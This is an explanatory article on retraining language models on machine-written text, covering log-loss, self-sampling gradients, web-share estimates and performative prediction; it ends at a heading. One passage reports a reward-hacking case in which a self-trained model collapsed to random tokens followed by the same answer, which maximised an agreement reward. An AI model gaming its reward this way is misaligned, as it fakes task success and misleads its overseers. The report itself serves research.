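# Retraining Language Models on Text Written by Language Models

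## How language model output returns to training data

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large collection of writing, much of it from the public web. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used language models to write a growing share of the web's new text. When developers collect the web again to train newer models, they also collect text that earlier models wrote. Researchers have studied this cycle mainly because of model collapse, the degradation of successive models that train on earlier models' output. A less familiar question is whether the cycle rewards a model for making future text easier to predict.

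### Prediction, log-loss and sampling

Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and computes a penalty. The usual penalty is *log-loss*, or cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token.

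If only "stove" and "table" can follow the phrase "She put the kettle on the", a model might give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The log-loss is then −ln 0.7, or 0.36, if the next word is "stove", and 1.20 if it is "table". A model that had given "table" a probability of only 0.01 would have a log-loss of 4.61 when "table" came next, so confident mistakes produce a high loss.

If people write "stove" in 70% of many such sentences, a model with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average log-loss of 0.611. An overconfident model with 0.9 and 0.1 does worse, at 0.765, and so does one that splits its probability evenly, at 0.693. On a fixed body of text, average log-loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. The loss that remains, here 0.611, is the *entropy* of the text, the part that nobody can predict from the context given. If people wrote "stove"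 90% of the time, the minimum would be 0.325. Average log-loss can therefore fall either because the model matches the text better or because the text has become more predictable.

A model's probabilities depend on its *parameters*, billions of adjustable numbers. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. A training program takes a batch of text as a fixed list of tokens, computes the gradient, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch. The last layer of the model is the simplest example. It produces a raw score for each token, which the model converts into a probability. The slope of the log-loss with respect to a token's score is that token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the one that occurred. If the model gives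 "stove" a probability of 0.7 and "table" 0.3, and the text contains "table", the slope is +0.7 for "stove" and −0.7 for "table", so a step against the slope lowers the score of "stove" and raises the score of "table".

The program generates text by *sampling*, which means drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. A setting called *temperature*, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw by raising them to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the kettle model's 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 0.845 and 0.155. As T approaches 0, the probability of "stove" approaches 1. The entropy of the text at T = 0.5 is 0.432, compared with 0.611 for the human text from which the model learned. Only sampling at T = 1 reproduces the model's own distribution, and deployed systems often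 use a lower temperature.

### One turn of the loop

A *generation*, one round of the loop, starts when a developer deploys a model and people begin to write with it. Law (2025) reports in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* that 87% of 879 content marketers used AI to create content or help create it. People vary in how closely they edit the result. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a survey of websites that consist mostly of machine-written prose, describes a site whose car-maintenance guides each opened with a stray scrap of code markup, almost certainly left over from a chatbot's reply. The survey also found 18 sites that shared one advertising account. Each covered one narrow keyword, such as eggs, and together they held over 290,000 posts.

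Programs called crawlers then follow links and save the pages they reach. Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation, publishes a large open archive of these pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that the training data of the most widely used language models includes filtered text from this archive. Between 2019 and 2026, an average crawl held 2.74 billion page captures, of which 1.59 billion yielded at least 500 characters of running text.

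Developers then remove pages from the raw crawl that are in unwanted languages, are very short, duplicate other pages (deduplication), or fail a quality filter, which uses rules or a classifier to pick out decent prose. He and Govindan applied similar steps to 50.31 million pages. Requiring English text of at least 200 tokens left 32.0% of the pages. A filter that other researchers had built for training data, which rejects repetitive text and long runs of bullet points, reduced that to 27.1%. Removing pages that shared more than half their content with others on the same site left 20.7%. None of these rules tests for machine authorship, and fluent machine-written text can pass them. Every site that He and Govindan later classified as mostly machine-written had supplied 15 pages that passed.

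The developer trains a new model on what is left and deploys it, and the next generation begins.

Developers also add machine text to training corpora deliberately. This *synthetic data* includes exercises, answers to questions and web pages that a model has rewritten in cleaner prose. The developer knows which model wrote the text, from what prompt and at what temperature, and can check it before using it. Nobody knows these details with confidence for machine text that returns through the web. Training treats both kinds of text the same way, but developers choose how much synthetic data to include and can only estimate how much other machine text comes in from the web. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, expect this accidental return to matter mostly for pretraining, the long first stage on general text, because later stages rely largely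 on freshly generated data.

### The synthetic share and the three data regimes

The *synthetic share*, α, is the fraction of a training corpus that language models wrote, by either route. Let P be the human distribution, the distribution of text that people would have written without the loop, and let Q be the distribution of text that models contribute. The next corpus then has the distribution (1 − α)P + αQ. Q depends on the deployed model, so the corpus does too. The *induced distribution*, D(θ), is the distribution of the next corpus after developers deploy a model with parameters θ.

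How α changes over many generations depends on how developers treat old data. They may *replace* it, discarding the old corpus each generation. They may *accumulate* data, keeping everything and training on the growing corpus. Or they may *accumulate and subsample*, keeping everything but training on a random sample of fixed size.

Suppose that the human corpus has one trillion tokens, that each generation's model publishes another trillion, and that people write nothing new. If developers replace the corpus with the latest model's output, the second model trains on no human text, so α is 1. If they accumulate, α is 1/2 for the second model and n/(n + 1) after n rounds of publishing, so 0.8 after four rounds and 0.9 after nine, but the original trillion human tokens stay in the corpus. If they subsample the accumulated text to one trillion tokens, α has the same values, but the amount of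 human text used for training shrinks, to about 200 billion tokens after four rounds. The real web is closest to accumulation, with the large difference that people keep writing.

### How much of the web language models write

Few web pages indicate how their text was written, so estimates of the machine-written share rely on a *detector*, a program that scores how machine-like a text is. Detectors flag some human text (false positives) and miss some machine text (false negatives), so the accuracy of an estimate depends on how well both error rates are known.

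*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Pew Research Center, an American research institute, examined a random sample of 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. It used Open Pangram, a freely available detector from Pangram, a company that sells AI detection. The study's methodology page, which covers 490,000 pages from 49 snapshots, reports two checks on the detector. In snapshots from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1% of pages, which is a fair estimate of its false positive rate. It also agreed with Pangram's commercial model on 96% of 62,370 pages, but even two mediocre detectors would agree on most pages, because people wrote most of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, which implies that chance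 alone would have produced agreement on about 90% of pages. Neither check directly measures how many machine-written pages the detector misses.

The 10% figure would be higher without the old pages in the snapshot. Among pages in the same snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. The 35% figure is less certain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and they are not a random subset. Still, the difference matters for the data regimes, because a developer who keeps only recent text trains on a much more synthetic mix than one who uses the whole snapshot.

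Ahrefs, a company that sells software for search marketing, counts differently and gets far higher figures. Law reports on 900,000 English pages, one per domain, that the company's crawler first detected in April 2025. Ahrefs' own detector classed 2.5% as purely AI-written, 25.8% as purely human and 71.7% as a mixture. The headline figure of 74% combines the purely AI-written and mixed pages, though some of the mixed pages are at most a tenth machine text. Law gives no error rates, and a false alarm on one paragraph is enough to move a human page into the mixed class. An earlier run of the same detector, in Ahrefs' *Everything your boss wants to know about AI search* (2025), covered 770,000 pages from January 2025 and classed 3.4% as purely AI-written, 75% as mixed and 21.6% as human. The small rise in the human share between January and April, while Pew's series was climbing, is more likely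 to be noise in the sampling or the detector than a real change.

The largest study's estimate also differs from Pew's, although both studies used the same archive and main detector. Visokay and colleagues drew 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They scored all the pages with Open Pangram and the English ones also with a second detector, Binoculars, and fitted a statistical model that corrects for both kinds of error. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). For English pages, the estimate is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's figure for a month earlier.

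Missed pages alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The standard correction subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged share, then divides by the detector's sensitivity (the fraction of machine text it catches) minus the false-positive rate. Using Pew's flagged share of 10% and false-positive rate of 1%, and the sensitivity of 0.72 that Visokay and colleagues measured on one English benchmark, this gives 0.09/0.71, or about 13%. To reach 32.8%, the detector at Pew's setting would have to miss about seven in ten machine-written pages. Part of the difference is probably due to what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and other boilerplate, then excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of captures. Pew used the whole body text of each page. The two teams also seem to have set the detector differently, since on English-only pages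 from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% for Visokay and colleagues and 1% for Pew.

Their credible interval surely understates the uncertainty about how much text on the web is machine-written. On the crawled pages, Binoculars separated machine text from human text hardly better than chance, so the estimate depends on one other detector. Its sensitivity ranged from 0.66 to 1.00 across English benchmarks and was only 0.36 for other languages. The direction of change is more certain than the level. The share grew by an estimated 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and 8.1 points a year after that.

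Three more studies count new pages or whole sites. Dolezal and colleagues took monthly samples from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages. Graphite, a marketing firm, counted only articles in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. A study by He and Govindan classified whole sites by combining the detector scores of 15 pages from each.

| Study | Sample | Detector | Machine-written share | False positives | Misses |
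|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025 | None above 50 words in their own tests | None above 50 words, except for text from two early models |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles in Common Crawl, published January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 49.9% mostly AI-generated in early 2026 | 1.4% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 2.0% |
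| He and Govindan | 117,069 English sites in Common Crawl, 2020 to July 2026 | Binoculars | 20.9% of sites from January to July 2026 mostly machine-written | 0.12% | About 2% for older models |

The low error rates come from easy tests. Graphite measured misses on 6,000 unedited articles from three models, but real publishers do edit. He and Govindan tested their own method more harshly, on sites they built with models released in 2026. It missed every site made with GPT-6 Sol (from OpenAI) or Claude Opus 5.5 (from Anthropic). Binoculars compares a text's log-loss, which measures how surprising the text is to one language model, with how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first. Low scores indicate a machine, but newer machine text can score as high as human text. The median page from the website builder Wix scored 0.86 in 2025 and 0.97 in September 2026, which is in the human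 range. Pangram's commercial detector still caught all the new Wix pages that He and Govindan gave it, but it is too expensive for large surveys. They therefore treat their 20.9% as a lower bound.

Graphite also reports that the AI share of new articles has been flat, near 50%, since early 2025. This finding and the acceleration in Visokay and colleagues' series can both be right. If half of new pages are machine-written, the machine-written share of all pages keeps moving toward half as new pages accumulate, and it moves faster if the volume of publishing grows.

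### Why a share of pages is not a share of training tokens

None of these numbers measures α, because a training corpus consists of tokens and pages differ in length. Suppose 24 of 100 pages are machine-written. If the machine-written pages are 400 words long and the human pages 1,200, machine text makes up 9,600 of 100,800 words, or just under 10%. If the lengths are reversed, it makes up 28,800 of 59,200 words, or nearly 49%.

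Visokay and colleagues count a page if a model generated or edited its text, even if a person wrote most of the sentences. One benchmark they used consists of texts that people wrote together with current models, and the models produced a median of 77% of the tokens.

Filters and deduplication then remove most of the pages, and may remove human and machine text at different rates. Developers also weight the remaining text. They may repeat an encyclopedia several times, use only a fraction of the crawl, and add books and code that no web survey covers. Favoring well-connected sites would lower α, because in August 2026 machine text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central tier of web domains and on 27.5% in the least central. Deliberately added synthetic data raises α by an amount that outsiders can rarely check. Common Crawl does not reach text behind logins, inside apps or on sites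 that block crawlers, so the surveys omit most of what people post on the big social platforms.

Even an exact α would not show which models wrote the text, because α includes text from all language models. Some of the theory, however, concerns a model that trains on text it generated itself (its *own samples*). A machine-written page from 2024 could come from any of several companies' models. Dolezal and colleagues list as an open question whether degradation requires a single lineage of models that trains on its own output or also occurs when many different models train on one another's output.

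### What "log-loss rewards it" can mean

A rising α makes future text easier to predict only if machine text is more predictable than the human text around it, and there is little direct evidence from the web on whether it is. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages resembled one another in meaning more than human pages did, with an average similarity score of 0.070 against 0.053. But when they compressed each page with Gzip, a standard compression program, pages from months with more AI text were no more or less compressible (a correlation of −0.02). Gzip compressibility is a very rough measure of predictability, because Gzip uses little beyond repeated strings within a page, while a language model can predict much more.

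The kettle example shows what would happen if machine text were more predictable. Suppose people write "stove" 70% of the time, and a model learns this exactly. Its users run it at temperature 0.5, and its output makes up half of the next corpus. "Stove" is now the next word in 77% of cases, and the lowest log-loss that any model can reach falls from 0.611 to 0.536. The next model has a lower loss because the earlier model's output made the text more predictable. Whether log-loss has *rewarded* anything depends on what "rewarded" means.

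In the narrowest sense, a reward is a gradient within one training run. The first model's gradient would push its parameters θ toward values whose published output will later be easier to predict only if it included the effect of θ on D(θ), the corpus that the model will induce after deployment. In the kettle example, the gradient did not include this effect. The temperature setting made the output easier to predict, and users chose that setting after training had ended.

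One can also mean a property of the point where retraining settles. Suppose that developers repeatedly retrain to the lowest loss on the corpus that the previous model induced, and that this process eventually settles. We can then ask whether the final corpus is more predictable than P, and whether its low loss has anything to do with why the process stopped there. Repeated retraining can reach such a point even if no single gradient points toward it.

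The remaining sense is an advantage when developers compare whole models across generations. Developers train several candidates and keep some of them, and they can judge the candidates partly by log-loss on fresh text. If one family of models has filled the web with its own phrasing, its successors may do well on fresh text for that reason and be kept. The developers' choices would then reward a model's effect on later text, even if no training run did.

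Text can also become more predictable with no reward in any of these senses. Suppose the next corpus contains only five sentences about kettles, all written by a model at temperature 1 with the human frequencies intact. The chance that all five contain "stove" is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they do, a model trained only on those sentences will reach a log-loss of zero on the phrase and will no longer produce "table" there. This is *drift*, a random change in frequencies that comes from finite samples and favors no particular content. *Selection* is a systematic change that occurs when people publish, keep or copy some outputs more than others. Either can lower the loss from one generation to the next, so a falling loss is weak evidence of a reward until someone has ruled out both.

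## The gradient from training on a model's own samples

If a developer samples text from a model at temperature 1 and then continues training the same model on that text with log-loss, the expected gradient is zero. On average, the parameters do not move, and the model's common phrases do not become more common. Real training nearly always departs from this simplest case, and the departures determine the direction in which the model moves.

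### Why the average gradient is zero

Let p(x) be the probability that a model assigns to a text x, and let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The log-loss on x is −log p(x), so a training step moves the parameters in the direction ∇log p(x), which equals ∇p(x)/p(x) by the chain rule.

The model writes x with probability p(x), so the average direction over everything it might write is the sum of p(x) × ∇p(x)/p(x) over all texts. The two factors of p(x) cancel, which leaves the sum of ∇p(x). A sum of gradients is the gradient of the sum, and the probabilities of all texts add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. In one line:

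Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = Σ ∇p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) = ∇1 = 0

The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the same derivation and describes the result as a standard property of probability distributions. Because p(x) is in the denominator, common texts have a small effect each time they come up and rare texts have a large one, which exactly balances the difference in how often they come up.

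The result also holds for whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the log-loss of the text is a sum with one term per token. With the earlier tokens fixed, the argument above applies to the next one. *DIA* (2026), a paper on training robot controllers, proves this version, in which the average gradient is zero in every context and therefore stays zero however the contexts arise. The text before the sampled part can be a user's prompt or half a page of human prose, as long as it is in the model's context during both sampling and training.

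The training program treats the sampled text as fixed. If it also accounted for how changing the parameters would change the text the model samples, the gradient would have another term, which is generally not zero.

### A three-token example

Suppose three words can follow "She put the kettle on the", and the model gives "stove" a probability of 0.5, "table" 0.3 and "floor" 0.2. The raw scores behind these probabilities are called *logits*. For each possible next word, the table shows the push on every logit, which is minus the slope of the log-loss with respect to that logit. The step size scales every push.

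| Next token in the text | Chance at temperature 1 | Push on "stove" | Push on "table" | Push on "floor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stove" | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| "table" | 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| "floor" | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, a push of −0.2 comes up 80% of the time and a push of +0.8 comes up 20% of the time, so the average is −0.16 + 0.16 = 0.

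At temperature 0.5, the model writes "stove", "table" and "floor" with frequencies of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The pushes in the table stay the same but occur in different proportions, so they average about +0.16, −0.06 and −0.09, and the model moves toward its most common word. In general, the average push on a token's logit is the token's frequency in the training text minus the model's current probability for it.

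### Noise, and successors that start from scratch

Individual steps can be nonzero even though their average is zero. A single sampled token pushes the logit of "stove" by 0.5 in one direction or the other. Averaging over a batch of m tokens shrinks the typical push to 0.5/√m, which is 0.05 for 100 tokens and 0.005 for 10,000. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when a language model repeatedly takes plain gradient steps on fresh samples of its own, its parameters form a *martingale*, a random process whose expected next value is always its present value. Like a gambler's money in a fair game, the parameters have no trend but do not stay at their starting values.

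Noise that averages to zero can still lower entropy on average. If a model gives "stove" a probability of 0.7 and "table" 0.3, its entropy is 0.611 nats. A shift of 0.1 toward "stove" lowers this to 0.500, and a shift of 0.1 toward "table" raises it to 0.673. If the two shifts are equally likely, the average is 0.587. Huang, Yan and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls whenever entropy is a concave function of the parameters along the possible steps. This condition need not hold everywhere in a real network.

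They also tested the prediction on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, by training it on its own answers to grade-school mathematics questions. Entropy fluctuated from step to step but declined over the run. They then reversed the sign of every update, making each sampled answer less likely. The average gradient is zero in both directions, and entropy still fell over the long run, through rare but large drops. The reversal should have raised entropy if the first decline had happened only because common answers are sampled more often and become more likely each time. The test used one model and one random seed. The same kind of noise removes rare text when it accumulates over generations.

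The balance also holds only at the exact parameters that produced the text. A new model trained from scratch starts with different ones. If it initially gives each of the three words a probability of 1/3 and trains on its predecessor's samples, the average pushes are +0.17, −0.03 and −0.13. They shrink to zero only when its probabilities match its predecessor's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the new model learns from these samples just as it would from any other text.

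A corpus usually mixes machine text with human text. When a model already matches its predecessor, the predecessor's plain samples contribute nothing to the expected gradient. The remaining gradient comes from the human text and is scaled by 1 − α, the human share of the corpus. On average, then, training on the samples with log-loss does not make the predecessor's text more predictable to the successor than it was to the predecessor. It does not correct the predecessor's errors either, so any correction must come from the human text.

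### Conditions that break the balance

**Temperature and truncation.** Many deployed systems lower the temperature and also *truncate* the probabilities, dropping the least likely tokens before each draw. If a system drops "floor" and rescales the rest, the model writes "stove" 62.5% of the time and "table" 37.5%. Both common words then gain, by 0.125 and 0.075, and "floor" loses 0.2.

*A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a model trains on its own samples drawn at a temperature slightly below 1, the average push on the logits is, to a first approximation, the same as if training directly minimized the model's entropy in each context. The log-loss gradient then pushes the model toward more predictable text within a single training run. This effect comes from the sampling temperature, since the gradient of the same loss averages to zero on text sampled at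 temperature 1.

**Missing prompts.** People who publish an article written by a chatbot usually leave out the prompt, so the model's successor trains on the text without the prompt that produced it. Suppose the model gives "floor" a probability of 0.6 when a user asks for a scene in an unfurnished house, and 0.2 without any prompt. Training on that scene without the prompt pushes the logit of "floor" up by 0.4 on average. Over a whole corpus, this moves the model toward the kinds of text users ask for.

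The size of this effect depends on how much the prompt changed the text. Some training methods create the mismatch deliberately. They give a reference solution to a copy of the model and train the model, which is not given the solution, to match the copy's predictions. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reproduced two such methods and found that the solution barely changed the copy's predictions and the gains in reasoning were weaker than earlier work had reported.

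**Text from a tuned model.** Pretraining produces a *base model*, which developers then tune to answer questions and follow instructions. The tuned model writes much of the machine text on the web, and the next base model trains on it. Even if both models started from identical parameters, tuning has changed the probabilities from which the text is sampled. In a small test with a different kind of tuning, Huang, Yan and colleagues tuned copies of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with rewards for correct mathematics answers, for 50, 100 or 200 steps. They then trained the original model on text from each copy. Before this training, the original model averaged 8.1 on three mathematics benchmarks, and the copies averaged 13.0, 17.8 and 23.8. After it, the original model averaged 16.8, 19.8 and 26.1, respectively. Training on the text passed on the effect of the tuning without using rewards.

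**Optimizers.** The gradient averages zero, but most training programs transform it before using it. Adam, a very common optimizer, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. On the first step, the estimate comes from a single gradient, so every parameter moves the same distance, in a direction set by its gradient's sign. If the three logits were themselves the parameters and the batch were a single token, the logit for "floor" would go up by one unit 20% of the time and down by one unit 80% of the time, an average change of −0.6. The average would be −0.4 for "table" and 0 for "stove". The rarer words' logits therefore fall on average, even though the average gradient is zero. This bias shrinks as the running estimate settles and as batches grow. The proofs by Huang, Yan and colleagues don't cover it because they assume plain gradient steps.

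*Weight decay* shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each step. On human text, the gradient counteracts the shrinkage wherever a parameter is useful for prediction. On a model's own samples, the average gradient starts at zero, so at first nothing opposes the decay. If the three logits were the parameters, they would drift toward each other and the probabilities would move toward 1/3 each, so this effect makes text less predictable. The effect can be tiny. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a decay of 0.01, at which a thousand steps shrink the parameters by about 0.001%.

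**Filtering and weighting.** *Sample What You Say* (2026) proves that if a developer gives each sampled text x a weight f(x) before training, the average gradient is Σ f(x)∇p(x), which is the gradient of the average weight of the model's output. A filter gives a weight of 1 to the texts it keeps and 0 to the rest, so training on the kept texts raises the chance that the model's output passes the filter, as a reward for passing would. Developers can also introduce weights without noticing. For example, dividing each text's loss by its length makes f(x) equal to 1/length, so the average update favors shorter texts.

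### GPT-2 trained on its own output

In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) had OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 write a passage, take one training step on it, and repeat with the updated parameters. In one run, the text was looping over phrases about a "final release" by step 100, and the run ended in pure repetition at step 133. The model's log-loss fell almost to zero on its own output but rose on human text. The collapse came sooner with higher learning rates and with larger models, across sizes from 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

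The published settings break the balance because the model sampled at temperature 0.8 and only from its 500 most likely tokens. For the three-token model, a temperature of 0.8 gives average pushes of only about +0.04, −0.01 and −0.03, but their signs are the same at every step and their effect grows as the model repeats itself. The batch size was one, so the noise was as large as it could be. A higher learning rate strengthens both the steady push and the noise, so the dependence on learning rate does not distinguish between them. A run at temperature 1 without truncation would have helped separate the two.

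*Training models on their own outputs*, a 2021 blog post, reports a few such runs, in which GPT-2 alternated between generating 4,000 tokens and training on them once. Below temperature 1, the model soon repeated itself. At 1 it tended to decay eventually, and above 1 it sometimes ended in noise. The post is cautious about drawing conclusions from so few runs, but the pattern matches what the average gradient predicts, with slow wandering at 1. The post also suggests applying the sampling temperature inside the loss, which would bring the average gradient back to zero because the model would train against the same probabilities it sampled from.

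Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, made a much finer comparison. He trained GPT-2 on its own text for nine generations at each of a series of temperatures, with five random seeds, then sampled from every resulting model under the same settings. The entropy of the word frequencies in the output fell at low training temperatures and rose at high ones, with the turning point at 0.997. In an idealized model with unlimited samples, the turning point would be exactly 1.

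The rest of the results fit less well. The number of different words started to rise only above a temperature of 1.035, and the most common word became less dominant from 0.927 upward. At temperature 1, the ninth generation used 43% fewer different words than the original model in texts of equal length, but used the remaining words more evenly. In the idealized model, the number of different words never changes. Finite sampling is an obvious reason for the loss, but Srivastava did not isolate it from other causes. Srivastava also removed the end-of-text marker before training, so even the runs at temperature 1 did not train on exactly the text that the model had produced.

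Word frequencies are also a poor guide to how predictable a text is. Srivastava ran a larger model at temperature 0.1 on 200 passages from novels and other books. Two draws of the next token after the same passage matched 90% of the time, but two draws from all the passages pooled together matched only about 2%. A model can put almost all its probability on one word at each point and still use a varied vocabulary, because the most likely word changes with the context. The turning point near 1 is therefore good evidence that temperature sets the direction of change, but weak evidence about the log-loss of the resulting text.

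### Self-training that raises scores

Li and colleagues had each model answer mathematics questions, trained it on all its answers without checking them, and repeated this with the updated model. The sampling temperature began at 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the model, and rose to 1 over the first two of three passes through the questions. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks. The score is the average of the percentages of problems that the model solved within 1, 8 and 32 attempts.

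| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, answering at temperature 1 | 38.2 |
| Untrained, answering at its best temperature (0.3) | 43.7 |
| Trained on samples at temperature 1 throughout | 44.6 |
| Trained on samples that started cold | 55.0 |

The cold start deliberately breaks the balance, and the 10.4-point difference between the last two rows is the clearest evidence that this matters. A push toward likely tokens adds no information about mathematics. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use the term *sharpening* for a shift toward responses that a model already scores highly, and describe low-temperature sampling as a rough form of it. Sharpening helps when likely responses tend to be correct. In a separate test without training, they drew 50 answers per question and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.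 Compared with always taking the likeliest next token, this raised accuracy in 24 of 42 model-task combinations and lowered it in 18.

Sharpening the predictions in each context separately would only have the same effect as lowering the temperature, which the second row of the table already includes. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to the parameters that all contexts share, because training on one answer also changes predictions in other contexts. In 7 of the 240 contexts they compared, the most likely next token had changed, which changing the temperature cannot do.

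A control experiment fits the formula for the average push. A student trained on fresh text from the original, frozen model solved 40.7% of the problems in one benchmark on the first attempt, while a student trained on its own latest text, with the same rising temperature, solved 65.0%. Once the temperature has reached 1, training on the frozen model's text pushes a sharpened student back toward its starting point. Training on the student's own text produces no average push, so the student keeps its gain.

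The run at temperature 1 is harder to explain, since its score rose from 38.2 to 44.6 even though sampling at that temperature does not bias the average update. The training did break other conditions for an average update of zero. It used a variant of Adam, averaged the loss over tokens, which favors short answers, and took two steps on each batch, so the second step used answers written by a slightly earlier version of the model. Li and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of their main runs, and choosing the best of several noisy scores raises the result even if the model has not improved. Their experiments do not separate these possible causes.

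Only two of the nine starting models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, improved on their untrained score at the best temperature by clearly more than the statistical uncertainty. On programming tasks, where sampling started above temperature 1, scores rose early in training and declined when it continued.

Filtering a model's samples gives the gradient a more explicit direction. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes only on those of their own solutions that they had accepted as correct, and first-attempt accuracy rose at each size. Shafayat and colleagues instead had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each question and rewarded those that agreed with the most common one. At its peak, accuracy on unseen problems was about double what it had been before this training. With two of the three training sets, the peak was close to the accuracy reached by training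 on the true answers. With the third, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement jumped.

The reward depends only on agreement, so a model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question. After the collapse, the model responded to every question with nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer.

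## Repeated retraining and the point where it settles

The average gradient on a model's own samples describes a single training run. Over many generations, each new model trains on a corpus that the previous model has altered, and the models may or may not converge. In the simplest case, they converge to the human distribution P. Sampling below temperature 1 changes the endpoint, and a model class too limited to represent P can also change it.

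### Stable and optimal models

The mathematics comes from research on predictions that affect what they predict. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants its model rates as risky. The higher rate makes those applicants more likely to default. The bank then retrains the model on outcomes that the earlier version helped to produce.

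Their framework represents this influence with the induced distribution, D(θ), which can describe any data that appear after deployment, not only a text corpus. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it induces:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest loss on the data it induces, with those data held fixed, so retraining on them would give the same model. *Repeated risk minimization* starts from any model and, at each step, finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the data the previous model induced.

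A version of the paper's coin example shows how the two kinds of model differ. Suppose a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and its prediction biases the coin, which lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The loss is the squared error. Repeated retraining moves θ from 0 to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25. At that stable point, the model predicts heads with probability 0.75, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

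The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It predicts 0.833, although the coin then lands heads only 76.7% of the time. Its average loss is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction biases the coin further and makes it easier to predict. Retraining the optimal model on its own data would not preserve this advantage, because the new model would predict 0.767.

In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A developer can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it once on the data it induces. To confirm that it is optimal, the developer would have to compare it with every other model, each on the data it would induce, and the developer has never seen most of that data.

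### When repeated retraining converges

Some loops have no stable point. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever a model predicts 1/2 or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues rule out such behavior with a condition on three constants.

*Sensitivity*, ε, limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models' parameters are a distance r apart, the data distributions they induce differ by at most εr in *earth mover's distance*, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Smoothness*, β, limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. *Strong convexity*, γ, requires the loss to be bowl-shaped as a function of the parameters, with a minimum curvature of γ, so that it rises by at least γr²/2 at a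 distance r from its lowest point.

Suppose two models are one unit apart. Their data differ by at most ε, so the gradients of the average loss on the two datasets differ by at most εβ. If the average loss has curvature of at least γ, a change of that size in the gradient moves its lowest point by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and repeated risk minimization approaches it from any starting model. After t rounds, the distance to the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the starting distance. With a factor of 0.5, seven rounds remove more than 99% of the distance.

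*Performative Prediction* also gives a counterexample for each assumption. The one without strong convexity uses the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y that always equals ε times the deployed parameter. The loss is lowest at θ = −1 when the deployed parameter is positive and at θ = 1 when it is negative, so retraining jumps between the two ends forever, however small ε is. Retraining can also fail to converge if the loss is strongly convex but not smooth, or if ε is γ/β or more. The theorem therefore needs its assumptions, but a particular loop that violates them may still converge.

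Stable and optimal models are close together when a model's influence on the data is weak. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, the distance between the two models is at most 2Lε/γ, where ε measures the strength of that influence. The two models coincide when ε is zero.

### Three generations of text

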